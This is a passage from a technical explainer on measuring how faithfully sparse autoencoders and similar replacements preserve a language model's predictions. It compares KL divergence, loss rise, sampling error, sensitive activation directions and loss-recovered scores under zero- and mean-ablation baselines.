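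His answer deals with improbable tokens but does not address plausible wrong ones, which can have a large weight in the KL divergence. Whether those matter depends on what the replacement is for. Someone who wants to know why a model makes a certain mistake needs a replacement that makes the same mistake. An SAE that dropped the features behind the mistake might lower the loss, but its KL divergence would still be positive. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of this kind of faithfulness, while the loss rise is better for measuring how much of the model's ability to predict text remains.

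KL divergence does not distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested this on 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, using benchmarks of coding, mathematics and other tasks. Across all versions of a model, higher KL divergence was associated with a lower average score, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, 17 for Qwen and 16 for Devstral, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significantly different from zero. In this group, KL divergence still correlated with how often either the quantised model or the original solved a problem that the other didn't (+0.94 and +0.55), but it poorly predicted whether those differences raised or lowered the quantised model's score.

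The rise in loss did no better here, even though it can be negative as well as positive. Its correlations with the benchmark scores in the same groups were +0.09 and −0.25. This evidence is limited, partly because the groups are small and partly because Nikolić and colleagues chose the cut-off so that the correlation below it was not significant. When they repeated the analysis on versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23, but selecting models with nearly equal scores also weakens any correlation. Small differences in either measure are at best weak evidence about which of two nearly faithful models performs better on tasks.

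### The direction of KL and the size of the vocabulary

Gurnee's argument for KL divergence holds only when the original model's distribution comes first. In that order, the divergence is weighted by the original model's probabilities, so it is large when the spliced model assigns too little probability to tokens that were likely under the original. Reversing the order weights it by the spliced model's probabilities, which makes it large when the spliced model assigns high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the original.

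Suppose a replacement cuts a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 and the other tokens share the difference in proportion to their original probabilities. Then $KL(p \,\|\, q)$ is 0.367 nats and $KL(q \,\|\, p)$ is 0.100. If the replacement raises the token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 instead, the two values swap. For small changes the two divergences are nearly equal, since both are about half the variance of the logit changes under $p$.

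The papers discussed here, like those mentioned earlier, use both orders. Gurnee and Nikolić and colleagues put the original model first, while *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the spliced model first in the end-to-end training objective. Only the order with the original first satisfies the identity above, so a reader comparing a published KL divergence with a rise in loss has to check which order the formula uses.

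Some researchers also sum over only part of the vocabulary, mainly to save storage. If they run the two models at different times, they have to keep the first model's distributions on disk. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 248,320 tokens in its vocabulary, Nikolić and colleagues put one full distribution at about 485 KB and a record of its 60 most probable tokens at 480 bytes. For a million positions, the full distributions take about 500 GB and the shortened records less than 0.5 GB. They add that a model rarely generates anything outside its top few tokens, so agreement on the rest has little practical importance.

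Their top-$k$ version works as follows:

1. Take the $k$ most probable tokens of each model, and rescale each model's probabilities over its own $k$ tokens so that they sum to 1.
2. Add up $\tilde p_v(\ln \tilde p_v - \ln \tilde q_v)$ over the original model's $k$ tokens, where the tildes mark the rescaled probabilities.
3. If a token is missing from the altered model's top $k$, use −10 for $\ln \tilde q_v$, since the logarithm of zero would make the result infinite.

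The floor of −10 can account for most of the result. With $k = 2$ in the three-token example, the original model's top tokens are A and B, and the spliced model's are A and C. Token B is missing from the spliced model's list, so the floor applies to it, and the top-2 divergence is 3.46 nats, about 18 times the full value of 0.191. The effect is much smaller with $k = 60$, because a token that drops off the list usually had little probability to begin with.

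Rescaling can also hide damage. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the spliced model gives them 0.4 and 0.2 and spreads the remaining 0.4 thinly over thousands of others. Both models have the same top two tokens in the same proportion, so the top-2 divergence is zero, but the full KL divergence is at least 0.226 nats. Treating all the remaining tokens as one extra token would avoid this problem. The resulting value never exceeds the full KL divergence, and it needs no floor unless the spliced model's list lacks one of the original's top tokens.

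Truncation is unnecessary in most splicing tests because the researcher can run both models on one batch of text, compare the full distributions, and discard the logits before the next batch.

### Sampling error

Both measures are estimated from a finite sample of text, but the loss rise has an extra source of noise because at each position it depends on which token comes next. In the three-token example, with $d = p$, the loss rise at a single position has a mean of 0.191 nats and a standard deviation of 0.65 nats, while the KL divergence at that position is 0.191 nats whichever token comes next.

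Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, estimate the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so the usual method samples texts from the first model and averages the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models give them. This estimate is right on average, but it is noisy and can be negative. They replace each sampled token's log-ratio with its exact average over the vocabulary, given the text so far. They prove that the new estimate is also right on average and that its variance is never higher.

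The KL divergence in a splicing test already includes this sum over the vocabulary. The loss rise corresponds to the noisier method, but with human text in place of text sampled from the original model. The match is incomplete because Amini and colleagues average over contexts that the first model wrote, while a splicing test usually uses contexts written by people. A KL divergence measured on web text could therefore be different on the model's own writing.

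In llama.cpp's measurements of the q4_K_M version of Llama 3 8B, the standard error is 2.5% of the value for the loss rise and 0.8% for the KL divergence. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of tokens, so the loss rise would need about 11 times as many tokens to match the KL divergence's relative precision. For the less damaged q6_K version, it would need about 170 times as many. KL divergence is therefore most useful for the best replacements, where the loss rise is hardest to separate from noise.

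Even the loss rise would be far noisier if the two models were scored on different text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for comparing two models on a benchmark, and they carry over to tokens. If $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the standard errors of the two models' scores and $r$ is the correlation between their scores on the same items, the standard error of the paired difference is

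$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

On separate samples the last term disappears. With equal standard errors, pairing multiplies the variance by $1 - r$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. The correlation between a model and a slightly damaged copy is much higher, such as 99.34% for Llama 3 8B and its q4_K_M version. Each one's perplexity is uncertain by about 0.04, so the difference would be uncertain by 0.054 on separate samples. With pairing, llama.cpp reports a difference of 0.175 ± 0.0046. An unpaired test would need about 140 times as many tokens to reach that precision. With the same number of tokens, it would fail to detect the damage to the q6_K version, whose perplexity is only 0.022 higher than the original's.

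The same reasoning applies to comparing two SAEs. If two research groups each report a loss rise on their own text, the difference between the two rises includes the sampling error of both tests. Much of that error cancels if each SAE is spliced into the model in turn, on the same tokens, and the losses are subtracted token by token.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors to handle dependence like that between neighbouring tokens, because they allow for correlation among items from the same source. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one. In a splicing test, the natural cluster is the sequence. If clustering by sequence had a similar effect, the standard error of 0.0016 nats estimated earlier for 410,000 tokens would be about 0.005 nats. An easy way to allow for this is to average the loss rise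 within each sequence and compute the standard error from those averages.

### What papers report

The rise in loss is the more common measure in papers on SAEs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, calls it a key evaluation metric and judges SAEs by it, although his training method minimises KL divergence together with reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists cross-entropy loss after splicing among the established ways to benchmark SAEs, and *SAEBench* reports the loss in scaled form, as loss recovered. Dunefsky et al. and Lieberum et al. also used the loss in their transcoder tests.

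Gao and colleagues report both measures and found that, when L0 is fixed and only the number of features varies, the KL divergence and the loss rise each follow a power law in the reconstruction error. The two measures should therefore rank such SAEs in nearly the same order, so the choice between them matters little. It matters more when the SAEs come from different training methods, since one method may produce errors that happen to correct the original model's mistakes.

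## Why equal reconstruction errors cause unequal damage

Two replacements with the same reconstruction error can damage the model's predictions by very different amounts, because later layers depend on some directions in activation space much more than on others. For small errors, a short calculation gives the amount of damage.

### The damage from a small error

Let $\delta$ be the error at the site, meaning the replacement's output minus the true activation, and let $\Delta z$ be the change it causes in the logits. (We wrote the entries of $\Delta z$ as $\delta_v$ in the previous section.) The next-token probabilities of the original and spliced models are $p$ and $q$, respectively.

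1. Over a short enough distance the later layers are close to linear, so $\Delta z \approx J\delta$. The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, has one row per vocabulary token and one column per entry of the activation. Each number in it is the rate at which one token's logit changes with one entry of the activation.
2. The softmax gives $q_v = p_v e^{\Delta z_v} / \sum_u p_u e^{\Delta z_u}$. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives an exact expression:

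$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \ln \sum_u p_u e^{\Delta z_u} - \sum_v p_v\, \Delta z_v$$

3. For small changes, the logarithm is about equal to the mean of the logit changes under $p$ plus half their variance. The mean cancels, and half the variance remains. With $F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, that variance is $\Delta z^\top F \Delta z$, so

$$KL \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta z^\top F\, \Delta z \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top J^\top F J\,\delta$$

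*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) proves the same result for steering, which adds a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour. It also shows that the part the formula leaves out shrinks with the cube of the error's length. The formula depends on the model only through the matrix $G = J^\top F J$, which differs from position to position because both $J$ and $F$ depend on the text.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that $G$ is the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at zero error, even though the formula uses only first derivatives of the network and the later layers are nonlinear. The term containing the network's second derivatives vanishes because it is multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero where the two distributions coincide.

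The loss rise does have a slope there. If $d$ is again the true distribution of next tokens, the identity from the previous section gives

$$\text{expected loss rise} \approx (p - d)^\top J\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

The approximation also omits a second-order term from the network's curvature, which does not drop out when $p$ differs from $d$. Reversing the sign of the error reverses the first-order term but leaves the approximate KL divergence unchanged. The first-order term averages out over a body of text unless the logit changes are correlated with the original model's mistakes.

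Loss and KL divergence can also disagree when errors are large. *ScopeSAE* (2026) presents an SAE design that gives the spliced model a lower loss than the original model. With 64 active features, its KL divergence is about 4.5 times that of a TopK SAE, and its normalised reconstruction error is 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the TopK SAE. The paper's explanation is that the reconstruction shifts probability towards the correct next token, which necessarily moves the predictions away from the original model's. That may be right, but this SAE is still a worse copy of the model than the TopK SAE.

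### A thousand dimensions, ten of which matter

Suppose an activation has 1,000 entries, and the predictions depend equally on 10 directions and not at all on the other 990. Then only the part of the error that lies in those 10 directions, $\delta_{10}$, does any damage:

$$KL \approx \frac{g}{2}\,\|\delta_{10}\|^2$$

where $g$ is the sensitivity in each of the 10 directions. Take $g = 1$ and errors of length 1. An error that lies entirely in the 10 directions gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. A random error spreads its squared length over all 1,000 dimensions, so on average only 1% of it falls in the 10 that matter, and the KL divergence is 0.005 nats. The first error does 100 times the damage of the random one, although both have a reconstruction error of 1. An error of the same length in the other 990 directions does none. A random error would have to be 10 times as long to do as much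 damage as one in the sensitive directions.

Real models are also much more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly for GPT-2 small at several layers and measured its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the sensitivity. The median effective rank was 2% to 17% of the 768 dimensions, or about 15 to 130 directions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or at most about 8 directions. This figure could be somewhat too low, because the full matrix was too big to compute and Wang and colleagues used a 50-dimensional approximation. Each measurement also covers only one context. Different contexts can have different sensitive directions, so a replacement that has to work on all text probably needs to reproduce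 many more than 8 directions accurately.

Comparing SAEs at equal L0 doesn't remove the problem. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 while each preserves something that the other distorts. For example, suppose one activation lies along the first axis and another lies along the second, and each is reconstructed with one active feature. One SAE makes the first activation slightly too short, and another SAE makes the second too short by the same amount. The two SAEs have the same error and L0, but if later layers depend only on the first axis, only the first SAE does any harm.

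### Where the approximation fails

The quadratic formula can be too high or too low once the logits change by more than a little. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the exact KL divergence is easy to calculate:

| Original probabilities | Change to one logit | Exact KL (nats) | Quadratic formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | +4 | 1.325 | 2.000 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | +10 | 4.307 | 12.500 |
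| 0.999 and 0.001 | +5 to the unlikely token | 0.133 | 0.012 |

*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives an exact version that accounts for both kinds of failure. If $p(t)$ is the distribution after a fraction $t$ of the logit change, then

$$KL = \int_0^1 (1 - t)\,\Delta z^\top F(p(t))\,\Delta z\; dt$$

The approximation uses $F$ only at the starting point. When two tokens start out equally likely, the variance under $p(t)$ falls as one becomes more likely, so the formula overestimates the damage. When one token starts out nearly certain, the variance grows as the unlikely token gains probability, so the formula underestimates the damage. In the last row, the unlikely token goes from 0.1% to about 13%, and the formula gives less than a tenth of the true value. Such underestimates are common in language models because many tokens, such as the second half of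 a common word, are nearly certain.

The later layers also complicate the relationship between error size and damage, because $J$ changes as the error grows. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) tests this directly on Llama-3.1-8B, though with a layer 3 reconstruction from a diffusion-based component instead of an SAE. With the error scaled to a quarter of its length, the KL divergence was 0.21 nats. Quadratic growth would give about 3.4 nats at full length, but the measured value was 0.73 nats. Doubling the full error raised the loss by a further 0.45 nats.

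Researchers often splice in reconstructions that are too inaccurate for the quadratic formula to predict their scores. The 0.86-nat loss rise on Gemma 2 2B mentioned earlier is almost certainly outside the formula's range. The formula still helps explain why an error's direction matters, but measuring how much it matters for a real SAE takes an experiment.

### SAE errors against random errors of the same length

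In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random vectors equally far from the true activations. He used residual-stream SAEs released by Joseph Bloom, with 32 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, and ran the model on 2 million tokens in sequences of 128. He replaced the activations at every position in one layer at a time, first with the SAE's reconstructions and then with the random vectors.

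The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the SAE reconstructions as in the other run, depending on the layer, and the loss rise was about 2 to 4 times as high. The two runs would have given similar results if SAE errors had no preferred direction. The whole distribution of KL values shifted, so a few terrible reconstructions can't account for the higher average. In the ten-direction example, an SAE error would need only 2.2% to 4.5% of its squared length in the sensitive directions, instead of 1%, to produce ratios like these.

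Bloom's SAEs tend to produce vectors that are too short, a known side effect of the sparsity penalty. Gurnee tested whether this caused the damage. Shortening the true activation to the length of the SAE's output, while keeping its direction, caused almost zero KL divergence. Stretching the SAE's output to the correct length made the KL divergence slightly higher. The damage therefore came from the reconstruction's direction, not its length.

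The other explanation was that SAE errors at different positions resemble each other and add up through attention, while independent random errors partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee overwrote the activation only at position 32 in 16,000 contexts and measured the KL divergence from that position onward. All the values fell, but the SAE still caused more than twice the KL divergence that the random vector did at position 32 and, except in layer 11, at position 33.

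The gap between the SAE's KL and that of random vectors varied a lot from token to token. For several tokens in layer 6, Gurnee drew 500 random vectors and compared their KL values with the SAE's. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and many did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at others. Rare tokens did not have larger gaps than common ones on average.

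On attention outputs the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, and more of the difference came from the length of the vector. Gurnee had expected a weaker effect, because replacing one layer's output changes the model less than replacing the whole residual stream. But that would lower the KL divergence for SAE and random errors alike, so it does not by itself explain the smaller ratio.

Gurnee was unsure what caused the gap. He first suggested that random vectors might be a bad baseline. He imagined activations that occupy 500 of 1,000 dimensions, where the other 500 have little effect on the model's output. Half of a random error's squared length would then fall in those other dimensions, and the quadratic formula gives a ratio of 2, near the bottom of his range. He also suggested that SAEs might drop features that are active on most tokens. In GPT-2 small, information about a token's position takes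 up about 20 dimensions, so an SAE may need about 20 active features for position alone. Omitting some of these could do more harm than adding slight noise to all of them.

Some readers thought the baseline fully explained the result. One commenter also got a conflicting result on the attention output of GPT-2's first layer, where a random perturbation caused a KL divergence of about 2.6 nats and the SAE caused 0.46. The commenter had matched the angle between the vectors instead of the distance, and the angle was large enough to make this unusually fragile layer break down. The commenter thought both results were probably correct.

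### A baseline shaped like real activations

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the experiment with better baselines in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers plausibly depend more on those high-variance directions. Lee and Heimersheim therefore drew two random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, subtracted one from the other, and perturbed the true activation in the resulting direction. In another version, they used the difference between two real activations from unrelated text.

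An earlier baseline by Heimersheim and Mendel moved each activation directly towards a random one. That direction includes the negative of the original activation, so the perturbation partly erases the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that it changed the predictions more. Using the difference between two unrelated vectors avoids this erasure.

They confirmed Gurnee's gap for random vectors with no preferred direction. With either of the new baselines, the average KL divergence was generally much closer to the SAE's. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values did almost the same damage as the covariance-matched vectors, but the agreement varied considerably between layers. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, say the effect disappears under such a baseline, which slightly overstates the result because the layers differed so much.

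Gurnee's result had suggested that something pushes SAE errors towards especially harmful directions. Lee and Heimersheim's result with the new baseline suggests that the errors are about as harmful as typical differences between activations. This is still a shortcoming, because a replacement with a limited number of features should ideally put its unavoidable errors where they do the least damage, and ordinary SAEs don't seem to do this.

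SAEs trained end to end, which learn from the spliced model's output, seem able to make large errors before the model's predictions change much. Lee and Heimersheim scaled each layer 6 SAE's error to a range of lengths. For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence rose along nearly the same curve as for the covariance-matched vectors. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low up to a length of around 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at this site is about 82.

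Among ordinary SAEs, errors of the same length did more damage when L0 was lower. A sparser SAE's errors are usually longer too, but reconstruction error measures only their length, so it understates how much worse the sparser SAE is.

### Why small errors do so little

In these experiments, the KL divergence barely changes for short perturbations, then rises roughly linearly with their length. The quadratic formula explains part of this plateau. Under that formula, an error a tenth as long causes a hundredth of the KL divergence, so the curve starts out flat for any smooth model.

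A better test for a real plateau is the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed activations in a late layer, which should grow in proportion to a small error if nothing dampens it. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, used this distance because they found that KL curves obscure the plateaus. They perturbed the last token of short prompts at layer 1 of GPT-2 small in steps of 0.5, where a typical activation has a length of about 56. The distance after the last layer grew slowly at first and then rose sharply. It rose most steeply at an average perturbation length of about 21 when they moved towards another real activation and about 26 when they moved towards a random one. The plateaus were more pronounced around real activations than around random points or artificial activations assembled from SAE features.

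One theory of why plateaus exist is that models compute with more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then have to overlap, so each active feature produces faint signals for others, which later layers must suppress to work properly. A random error is nearly perpendicular to every feature direction, so it changes each feature's signal only a little, and later layers suppress most of the change. An error of the same length along a few feature directions changes those features' signals too much to be suppressed.

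A commenter on Gurnee's post used this theory to argue that his result was tentative evidence in favour of SAEs. If an SAE has found the right directions and only gets the strengths slightly wrong, its errors lie along real features and should do more damage than random ones. Gurnee thought the explanation must be more complicated, because it predicts that SAE errors are always far worse than random vectors, and many of his weren't. A bad SAE could also produce the same result, because an SAE that misses a feature completely makes an error along that feature's direction too. Gurnee agreed with another commenter that something like this was probably happening.

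Later research has found plateaus in larger models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that OLMo-7B has regions where small changes to the activations hardly affect the output, with sharp boundaries between them. Untrained models lack these regions, and the boundaries get sharper with more training and in larger models. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) also finds that Llama and other models respond differently to natural activations than to synthetic ones.

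Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether plateaus are narrower along feature directions in six models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. They rotated an early activation towards a candidate feature direction, towards a second one, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded how far each rotation went before the late layers responded strongly. They obtained most of the candidates by averaging the difference between paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then fitted an exponent $p$ (unrelated to the probabilities above) to the model

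$$\text{response} = \text{function of } \sum_i w_i\,|\text{perturbation along direction } i|^{\,p}$$

With an exponent of 2, the sum is a quadratic form, like the KL approximation, and no set of directions is special. With a higher exponent, a mixture of directions has less effect than the quadratic form predicts. The exponent was about 2.3 for the directions from paired prompts, a little above 2 for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, and about 2 for random directions. At 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% longer to get the same response. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only pairs, but if the same exponent held for a mixture of 100, the difference would be about 35%, which would help to explain why random errors have so little effect.

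They also report that sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, varied by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions. Together with Wang and colleagues' measurements, this makes it likely that direction matters at least as much in larger models as in GPT-2 small. But none of these 2026 experiments compares an SAE's reconstruction with random vectors at the same distance, so Gurnee's ratios shouldn't be applied to larger models.

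### The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error

Engels and colleagues instead split SAE errors by fitting a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation. They call the predicted part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. They used about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the map on 150,000 and testing it on the rest.

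The errors were surprisingly regular. A linear map from the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE, and a separate linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. The SAEs' outputs were about 10% too short, but this shrinkage accounts for little of the linear error (the part the map predicts). If shrinkage were the main cause, that error would point almost exactly along the activation. Larger SAEs also mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

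It's plausible that linear error contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet, while nonlinear error is something else. Engels and colleagues took an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear error left a larger fraction of variance unexplained (0.59 versus 0.54), and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test.

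Engels and colleagues tested whether nonlinear error is noise that later layers suppress, in which case it would do little damage. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back to the reconstruction one at a time and measured how much of the loss increase each removed. Each part accounted for a share of the increase roughly proportional to its size, with linear error perhaps accounting for slightly more than its share. In terms of the quadratic formula, the two parts fall on sensitive directions to about the same extent.

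As SAEs in the middle layers gained features at a fixed L0, the linear part of their error shrank but the nonlinear part stayed about constant. If that trend continues and nonlinear error keeps contributing to the rise in loss, that rise will level off above zero however wide the SAE becomes. A more powerful method for choosing feature strengths lowered the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

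### When reconstruction error does track the damage

Reconstruction error can still be a good guide to the damage within one family of SAEs. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\delta\delta^\top$ over positions, which records how large the errors are in each direction. If $G$ were the same at every position, then

$$\text{average KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tr}(G\,\Sigma) \qquad \text{reconstruction error} = \text{tr}(\Sigma)$$

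where $\text{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If all errors get shorter by the same factor and keep their directions, both quantities fall in the same proportion. A change in training method can alter the directions, and then the same reconstruction error goes with a different KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found both patterns. Their power laws between error and damage, from the previous section, hold for SAEs that differ only in width. If the mix of error directions stayed the same as SAEs got wider, the quadratic approximation would give an exponent of 1, so a different exponent would suggest that the mix changes.

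On GPT-2 small with an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs gave a lower loss than SAEs with other activation functions at the same reconstruction error. Part of the reason could be that a sparsity penalty shrinks feature activations, which causes error along feature directions. When Gao and colleagues re-optimised the strengths of the active features after training, both the reconstruction error and the loss improved, but this closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs. The rest must come from which features the SAEs learn and which ones they activate.

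The power law also fails within a single SAE if someone changes $k$, the number of features it keeps, after training. When Gao and colleagues raised $k$ slightly in trained TopK SAEs, the reconstruction error still fell. Raising it much further made the error substantially worse, but the loss worsened less. The extra features apparently add errors in directions that the later layers are not very sensitive to, so a curve fitted to SAEs at their training $k$ would overestimate the damage. Training on a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors at $k$ and $4k$ prevented most of the deterioration but made the SAE slightly less accurate at $k$ itself.

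## Scoring the loss against zero-ablation and mean-ablation

A loss rise of 0.1 nats may be a large or small share of what a site contributes to a model's predictions, so many papers divide it by the rise from ablating the same site. Ablating means overwriting the site's activation with a vector that carries no information about the text. These papers call the resulting score "loss recovered".

### The formula

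Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, took the score from Anthropic's 2023 work on SAEs. They define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the model's loss after zero-ablation. *SAEBench* has a version that looks different, $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{\text{orig}} - H_0)$. Here $H^*$ is the spliced model's loss and $H_0$ is the zero-ablated loss, which is easy to mistake for the original one. Adding and subtracting $H_{\text{orig}}$ in the numerator shows that the two versions are the same:

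$$\frac{(H^* - H_{\text{orig}}) + (H_{\text{orig}} - H_0)}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} = 1 - \frac{H^* - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the spliced model has the same average loss as the original, though its predictions may still differ. A score of 0 means that the replacement raises the loss as much as zeroing the site does. The score is negative if the replacement raises the loss more than zeroing does, and above 1 if it lowers the loss below the original model's. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report scores of −3.5% for one SAE on an attention output in Pythia-2.8B and 127% for one in the last layer of Gemma-7B.

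Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 3 with an SAE spliced in and to 13 when the site is set to zero. The score is $1 - 1/11$, or 91%, even though a rise of 1 nat cuts the typical probability of the true token to 37% of what it was. If mean-ablating the site gives a loss of 7, the same SAE scores only $1 - 1/5$, or 80%, against that baseline. A high score, such as the 98.2% that Gao and colleagues reported for an SAE on GPT-4, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

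### What zeroing a site does to the model

Zeroing the residual stream at every position removes everything the model has computed about the text, including which tokens it contains. The later layers then receive only zero vectors, so they can only produce the same prediction at every position of any text.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a zero-ablated loss of 12.4534 nats at the last layer of Gemma-7B. Gemma's output covers 256,128 tokens, and $\ln 256{,}128$ is 12.4534, so the zeroed model gives every token the same probability. Zeroing the stream earlier raises the loss further, to 16.2 nats at layer 6, 30.4 at layer 13 and 19.6 at layer 20, which means the model makes confident predictions that are usually wrong.

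Those higher losses are odd because Gemma has no bias terms, so a residual stream set to zero should stay at zero through all the later layers and give the same uniform prediction. The ablation may have skipped some positions, such as the start-of-text token, and later attention layers may have spread the activations there to other positions. If so, this detail of the procedure added almost 18 nats to the layer 13 baseline.

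Pythia models do have bias terms, so their later layers turn zeros into a fixed prediction other than an even guess over the vocabulary. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) reports zero-ablated losses of 8.93, 12.73 and 8.75 nats for the residual stream at layers 1, 3 and 5 of Pythia-70M. An even guess would give a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the zeroed model does better than that at layers 1 and 5 and worse at layer 3.

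Zeroing the output of a single MLP or attention layer is usually much milder. The layer then adds nothing to the residual stream, but everything from earlier layers still gets through. These are the increases in loss from zeroing each site in Gemma-7B, whose original loss was 2.543 nats in the measurements of Rajamanoharan and colleagues:

| Layer | Residual stream (nats) | MLP output (nats) | Attention output (nats) |
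|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13.61 | 0.234 | 0.187 |
| 13 | 27.82 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 17.05 | 0.146 | 0.030 |
| 27 | 9.91 | 23.57 | 0.539 |

The last MLP is an exception. Deleting it raises the loss more than deleting the whole residual stream after it, presumably because the unembedding matrix produces confident but wrong predictions when that MLP's contribution is missing from the stream.

### Why scores from different sites can't be compared

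The numbers in the table are the denominators of the score, which range from 0.014 to 27.82 nats within one model. A replacement that raises the loss by 0.1 nats would score 99.6% on the residual stream at layer 13, 57% on the MLP output at layer 6, and −121% on the MLP output at layer 13.

Actual SAEs show the same effect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues were testing the gated SAE, a design that decides which features are active separately from how strong they are. Three of their gated SAEs at layer 13 have similar sparsity:

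| Site | L0 | Loss rise (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 31.8 | 0.1057 | 99.6% |
| MLP output | 36.0 | 0.0107 | 76.4% |
| Attention output | 28.1 | 0.0051 | 63.8% |

Of the three SAEs, those with higher percentage scores do more damage to the model. The one with the best score does about 20 times as much damage as the one with the worst.

Comparing scores across layers can mislead in the same way. One gated SAE on the last MLP scores 96.5% even though it raises the loss by 0.83 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the true token by more than half. The score is high because the baseline is so large, at 26.1 nats.

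A small denominator also magnifies small differences in loss. On the attention output at layer 13, a gated SAE with an L0 of 13.2 scored 76.6%, while one with an L0 of 28.1 scored 63.8%. Their losses differ by only 0.0018 nats, a gap that sampling noise or a slightly unlucky training run could easily produce, so the scores are weak evidence that using more features made things worse.

Negative scores are most informative when the zero-ablated loss is known. At layer 5 of Pythia-70M, the last layer, Mendoza-Smith's standard SAE scored −0.55. The original loss was 3.44 and the zero-ablated loss was 8.75, so the spliced loss was about 11.7 nats. Another SAE at that layer scored −0.35 even though its relative reconstruction error was only 0.375. Mendoza-Smith takes this to mean that the layer's output is hard to reconstruct without disrupting the unembedding. Zero-ablating the layer produces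 a fixed, low-confidence prediction, while a distorted activation can cause a higher loss by making the model confidently wrong.

### Mean-ablation and its choices

Mean-ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. Later layers may rely on a component of the activation that is the same for all text, and zero-ablation removes this component along with everything that varies. Mean-ablation keeps the constant component, so it comes closer to measuring what the site contributes about the particular text.

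The average depends on several choices. A mean over web text will differ from a mean over code, and including the start-of-text token, whose activation can be unusually large, may shift the mean noticeably. Researchers can also take one mean for all positions or a separate mean for each:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s,t} x_{s,t} \qquad\qquad \mu_t = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} x_{s,t}$$

Here $x_{s,t}$ is the activation at position $t$ of sequence $s$, $S$ is the number of sequences and $N$ is the total number of activations. The per-position mean preserves information about each token's position, which the ablated model can use, so the baseline loss is probably a little lower and the scores are stricter.

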